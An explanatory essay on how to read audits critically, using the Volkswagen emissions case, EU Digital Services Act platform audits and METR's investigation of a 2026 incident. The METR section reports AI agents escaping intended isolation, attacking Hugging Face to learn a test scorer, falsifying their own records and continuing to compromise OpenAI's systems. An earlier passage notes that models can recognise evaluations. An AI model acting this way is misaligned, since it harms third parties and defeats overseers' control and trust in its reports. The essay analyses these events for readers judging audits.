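A high reading on the road doesn't prove cheating, since a steep climb can make an engine work much harder than the official test does. Thompson and colleagues didn't accuse anyone or name the manufacturers. Vehicles A and B were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that when American regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars had a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests. The software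 detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands had sold about 590,000 such vehicles.

A good result is less trustworthy if the company could have recognised the test, especially if the report contains no evidence from ordinary use. Software can behave well only during tests if it has some way to detect them. A published schedule of driving speeds makes a test detectable, and 50 accounts that all sign up on the same day and browse at the same hour might too. If the auditor keeps the timing secret and varies the routes, devices or behaviour, the company has to behave well almost everywhere or risk getting caught.

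A second source of evidence helps when the platform recognises an auditor's test accounts. Suppose real teenagers see ten gambling advertisements per 1,000 posts, but the platform recognises nine in ten test accounts and shows those accounts none. The test accounts will average one per 1,000. Adding more accounts of the same kind will only make the wrong figure look more precise, and the limit an auditor calculates from thousands of clean tests means little if the platform recognised the tests. Records from real teenagers would still show about ten per 1,000, so the auditor would see the mismatch. The second source has to be independent, because two spreadsheets from the same company database will agree even if the database is wrong.

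AI models may recognise a test even if no one programmed them to. Goyal and colleagues mention that models are becoming "eval-aware". In their experiment, an auditor who saw only final answers could not detect manipulation.

### Auditors who depend on the company

Volkswagen neither commissioned nor paid for the road study. By contrast, platforms choose and pay the firms that audit them each year under Article 37 of the EU's DSA (text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*).

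The law prohibits the most obvious conflicts of interest. The firm's fee can't depend on the result, and the firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It also can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. But a firm that hopes to be rehired each year still has a reason to keep its client happy.

The platform also supplies much of the standard it is audited against. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor compliance. Suppose a platform aims to review 90% of reported scams within a week and manages 92%. An auditor who thinks a week is too long would normally rate it "positive with comments" instead of "negative". According to the *Internet Regulation Updater* from Deloitte, which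 carries out these audits itself, the final rules dropped any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria, as audit firms and platforms had asked.

In other respects the rules are strict. The platform must give the auditors access to its data, systems and staff, and it must not influence their choice of methods. For algorithmic systems, the auditors should run tests, which can include scraping the live service. An auditor who used all these powers could learn far more than most outside researchers.

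Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, looked at what auditors did in the first round. They read the public reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors had checked the same legal duties in very different ways:

| Platform and auditor | Can users control their recommendations? | Does the platform know who is a minor? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings, but didn't report the size of the effect | Reported "reasonable accuracy", with no figure or method |
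| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Accepted the age that users had stated |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Reported too little evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of a European Commission investigation |

TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their evidence. The other platforms received positive conclusions, although their auditors faced much the same difficulties. A ranking of the platforms based on these conclusions might therefore reflect how candid the auditors were rather than how the platforms differed.

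The researchers compared this approach with audits that use test accounts. They didn't run one for *Beyond the Checkbox*, so their comparison rests on reasoning rather than on results from both methods. But their institute's later audit of advertising to minors on TikTok did much of what they recommend. It measured what accounts received, which none of the four official reports appears to have done. The official audits covered many more duties, including some that test accounts can't examine, such as security and the company's internal organisation.

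Auditors have good reason not to rely on what a platform states about itself. In earlier research, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, so the missing figures may be in confidential annexes. They also develop audits that use test accounts, which gives them an interest in finding the official audits inadequate.

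A paid auditor can still judge a company harshly. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

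FTI had also been X's first auditor. It wrote a relatively critical report, with negative opinions on matters the Commission was investigating. X then changed auditors, while most platforms kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). This doesn't prove that X was punishing FTI, but other audit firms will have noticed that FTI lost a client after writing a critical report.

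When a company pays for its own audit, the auditors' criticisms are fairly credible because they have little to gain by inventing them. Favorable findings need more support, and readers should check whether the auditors gathered evidence themselves or accepted the company's description. Solarova and colleagues think policymakers have overlooked options such as rotating audit firms or funding auditors publicly.

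### Questions the company agreed to

An auditor who takes no fee can still depend on the company for access, data and permission to ask certain questions. A good example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. During a hacking test, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

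The three investigators, one of them on contract from Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI and these seven agreed questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI put them to use internally or only tested them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
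6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the seventh question. It was a fair question because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But asking it also makes it more likely that the answer will partly excuse the company.

The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned remedies would help. A customer or regulator might care about these questions most. OpenAI could truthfully say that independent researchers had investigated the attack, and a casual reader might conclude that the researchers had checked the company's safeguards.

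The investigators also depended on OpenAI in other ways. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, so the team couldn't query it. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to get through more than 1,000 very long transcripts, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol's analysis was deceptive. METR stands by its conclusions, but it disclosed that wanting to stay on good terms with AI companies and not discourage them from inviting investigators had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction.

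The team's checks on the data are more reassuring. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They had good reason to check, because some agents had experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained a fake entry.

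Readers should look for a list of the questions an audit excluded before they read its findings. If the report doesn't have one, they can write down the questions they would have asked and check how many the auditors covered.

### Systems that change after the audit

METR's investigation did not cover events after 13 July 2026. OpenAI has said that its agents continued to compromise the company's systems after that date.

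Official platform audits also go out of date. The first ones covered August 2023 to June 2024, and the public reports appeared in late 2024, when some of the evidence was more than a year old. Platforms change much faster than that. By the time Solarova and colleagues finished *Beyond the Checkbox*, TikTok no longer showed the explanations of its recommendations that their institute had studied. A change can also make an unfavourable finding obsolete. US regulators approved modifications for many of Volkswagen's diesels in 2017 and 2018, so the road study's figures don't apply to modified cars.

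A finding written in the present tense without test dates deserves caution. If a report states only that a feed "shows" minors certain advertisements, the reader can't tell which version of the feed was tested. EU rules require the period covered by each audit to begin where the previous one ended, and expect auditors to allow for changes to the service when they choose their samples. A firm that tested a setting only once, in June, therefore has little basis for an opinion on the whole year.

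Repeating a full audit every month would cost too much, but an auditor can repeat a small part of it. Suppose scam advertisements made up 2% of posts during the audit. Every month afterwards, new test accounts collect 200 posts, and if nine or more contain such an advertisement, the auditor investigates whether something has changed and what. If nothing has changed, the count will reach nine in only about 2% of months. If an update has raised the share to 6%, the auditor has about an 85% chance of noticing in the first month, as long as the posts are close to independent.

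### Claims that go beyond the sample

Thompson and colleagues had tested three vehicles, and they wrote that their conclusions applied only to those three. Solarova and colleagues were less careful about one part of their TikTok audit. They concluded that TikTok "demonstrates formal compliance" with the ban on profiling minors for advertising. A newspaper could easily turn this into "TikTok doesn't profile minors for advertising", but the evidence is much narrower:

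| Part of the claim | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|
| "TikTok" | The For You feed on TikTok's website, through German internet addresses |
| "doesn't" | Ten days in December 2025 |
| "profile" | Whether an advertisement's topic matched the account's interest |
| "minors" | Three test accounts with stated ages of 16 or 17 |
| "advertising" | 28 advertisements bought through TikTok, of which one account received 21 and another none |

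Four of the 28 matched, or 14%. Even if the advertisements were independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 31%. The count of 28 is also uncertain, because software sorted the videos, and it identified the type of advertisement correctly in about 90% of the 113 that two of the researchers checked by hand. A match can also occur without profiling, since a platform could place a make-up advertisement after a make-up video without using any data about the viewer.

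The evidence does support this sentence:

In a ten-day test of TikTok's website from Germany in December 2025, three accounts with stated ages of 16 or 17 received 28 advertisements bought through TikTok. The advertisements showed no clear sign of profiling, but there were too few to rule it out.

It makes a worse headline, but another researcher could check every part of it.

An auditor can also overclaim in the other direction, by reporting a violation that did not happen. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues suggest concluding that a platform profiles minors unless minors get significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults. Suppose 20% of adults' advertisements match their interests but only 10% of minors' do, the rate expected by chance. With 30 advertisements from each group, the difference would fall short of statistical significance about four times in five,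 and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the platform profiles minors. A smaller sample would make this error more likely. The actual TikTok audit used a sounder method, comparing minors with other minors who had different interests.

### A checklist for readers

These questions apply to any audit. The second column shows where to look for the answer in an official DSA audit report, which has to follow a template.

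| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor, and what else has the firm sold the company? | The declaration of interests, and the contract in the annex |
| Who set the standard? | The platform's benchmarks, and any comments on them |
| Did the auditors test the system or only read about it? | The description of methods |
| Could the company have recognised the tests? | The description of methods, though it may not cover this |
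| Does an independent source agree? | The evidence, and the list of third parties consulted |
| What did the auditors leave out, and why? | The explanation of anything they couldn't audit |
| How many cases did they examine, and how did they pick them? | The reasons for the sample's size and selection |
| When did they test, and which version? | The period covered, and the dates of the procedures |
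| Does the summary go further than the findings? | The overall opinion, next to the conclusion on each duty |
| What has the company done since? | The implementation report, due within a month of receiving any recommendations |

### Whether companies change after an audit

The evidence on this is thin. KPMG (2026) compared the first two years of DSA audits and found that opinions had improved:

| Opinion | First year | Second year |
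|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Platforms may well have fixed some of what their auditors criticised, but they may also have documented their procedures better or chosen easier benchmarks, and X had changed its auditor. There is no comparison group of similar, unaudited platforms. KPMG also sells these audits, so it benefits if they appear to work.

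A company can receive a negative audit opinion and carry on. Article 37 lets a platform reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken. Pornhub still doesn't verify ages across its site after two negative ratings. In 2026 the Commission reached a similar view to the auditor's, making a preliminary finding that Pornhub was failing to protect minors, according to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* (2026). The Commission had opened its case in May 2025, and it isn't clear how much the audits contributed.

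The regulator's guidance has had a more visible effect, at least on what companies report. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure their own child protection against them. They caution that the companies' reports don't show whether users are safe.

Companies may find it easier to repair particular defects, as Huawei did in Britain, than to change how they work.

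Volkswagen changed the most, after regulators acted on the findings of the road study by Thompson and colleagues. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first notice of violation in September 2015, 16 months after the study appeared, and announced a week later that it would start screening vehicles for this kind of software. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Regulators approved the first modifications to its cars the same month, more than two and a half years after the study was published.
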